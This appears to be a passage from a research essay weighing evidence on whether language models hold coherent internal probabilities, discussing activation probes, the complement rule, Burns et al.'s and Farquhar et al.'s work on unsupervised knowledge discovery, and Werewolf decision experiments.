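Some of the results support Zhu, Yan and Griffiths's view that models lose information when they state a probability. The network processed the two questions in a test pair separately, so nothing forced their probabilities to add up to one, but the sums were close to one even for dice that had not appeared in training. The recovered values also tracked the correct ones, although the researchers had not trained the network on correct answers. At one of the nine layers they examined, the correlation with the correct values was 0.89 for the training questions, compared with 0.80 for Gemma's stated probabilities.

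However, the training rewarded the network for finding a feature that reverses between a question and its opposite, and many features do. In pairs of dice questions, "greater than 15" becomes "15 or less", so the direction of the comparison reverses whatever the probabilities are. Even a constant answer of 50% obeys the complement rule, because the answers to the two questions add up to 100%.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) describes an earlier method with a similar weakness. To look for truth in a model's activations, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, while discouraging probabilities near 50%. They reasoned that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way.

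Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy these requirements perfectly. They also added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many classifiers learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the classifiers predicted her opinion.

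Zhu, Yan and Griffiths recovered something related to probability, so this objection applies only in part. But the complement rule didn't determine which end of the scale meant "likely", because the chance of the opposite event satisfies the rule equally well. As a result, the recovered values correlated negatively with the correct ones at the four earliest layers they examined.

The rule doesn't determine the scale either. Doubling the log-odds turns 75% and 25% into 90% and 10%, which still add up to 100%. The researchers set the scale with a value from their training settings, not from the model's behaviour.

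The recovered number might also be little more than the answer Gemma was about to give. Its correlation with the stated probabilities was 0.90, and the researchers took it from the last layer before the output. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that activations can reveal the number a model will write before it starts writing it. One way to test this would be to change the recovered number inside the model and see whether the stated probabilities changed to match. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths proposed such an experiment but didn't run it.

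Without the sign-reversal task, the information about probability may have been spread over several of the ten numbers, and the researchers used only one. The high incoherence in that version therefore doesn't show that the activations are incoherent. The results are better evidence that the activations contain information about probability than that they contain coherent probabilities.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides stronger evidence of internal probabilities. The researchers gave models long sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. They could calculate the correct probabilities of the hidden states from the mathematics of each process, so they knew in advance what to look for. Linear functions of the models' activations recovered these probabilities, and controls ruled out the explanation that the models had represented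 only their predictions of the next token. However, the researchers trained these functions on the correct probabilities, and tracking an artificial process over thousands of tokens is a different task from judging the chance of rain or an election result.

### Three separate claims

Saying that a model has coherent beliefs behind its answers combines three claims:

- One latent number predicts the model's answers about an event.
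- That number is a probability.
- The numbers for related events obey the rules of probability.

Smolin and Wilder provide good evidence that a single number, z, predicts the answers of highly capable models, at least for decisions about one yes/no event. This doesn't show that z is a probability because, as Junker notes, a latent variable of this kind is fixed only up to a transformation that preserves order. For example, replacing z with z² and a threshold of 20% with one of 4% would leave every decision the same. But if z were 80% for an event and 20% for its opposite, the new values would be 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68 rather than 1.

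Zynda (2000) made a similar point about people in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Choices that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, if we change the account of how the person makes decisions. Edward Elliott, in a draft of *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, asks whether such alternatives describe a different psychology or only use different notation.

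Smolin and Wilder avoid the ambiguity by requiring stated probabilities to equal z on average, so z includes any bias in those statements. For example, in the probability-theory-plus-noise model with d = 0.1, a latent probability of 5% produces an average report of 14%, so z would be 14% rather than 5%.

The instructed thresholds provide a partial check. If decisions followed the latent probability and only the reports were biased, a model told to act at 5% would seem to act at a z of 14%. Smolin and Wilder show thresholds for three models, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed values, which is evidence against a large bias in its reports alone. But the prompts told the models to reason first, so a model that wrote down a biased estimate and compared it with the threshold would also seem to follow the instruction.

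The claim about related events needs separate evidence, because a model can act consistently on incoherent beliefs. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the law of total probability. The dice experiment tested only the complement rule.

Smolin and Wilder asked about only one player in each Werewolf case, so their results don't show whether a model's beliefs about different players are consistent. In one game, two of the eight players are werewolves, and the first night's victim turns out to be a villager. The player with the role of doctor then has six players left to suspect, and their probabilities of being a werewolf must add up to 2. A model could give each of them a 50% chance, for a total of 3, and each number could still perfectly predict its votes and bets about that player. Giving a model the same 16 prompts about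 each of the six players would show whether the recovered beliefs add up to 2, with much less noise than a single stated probability for each.
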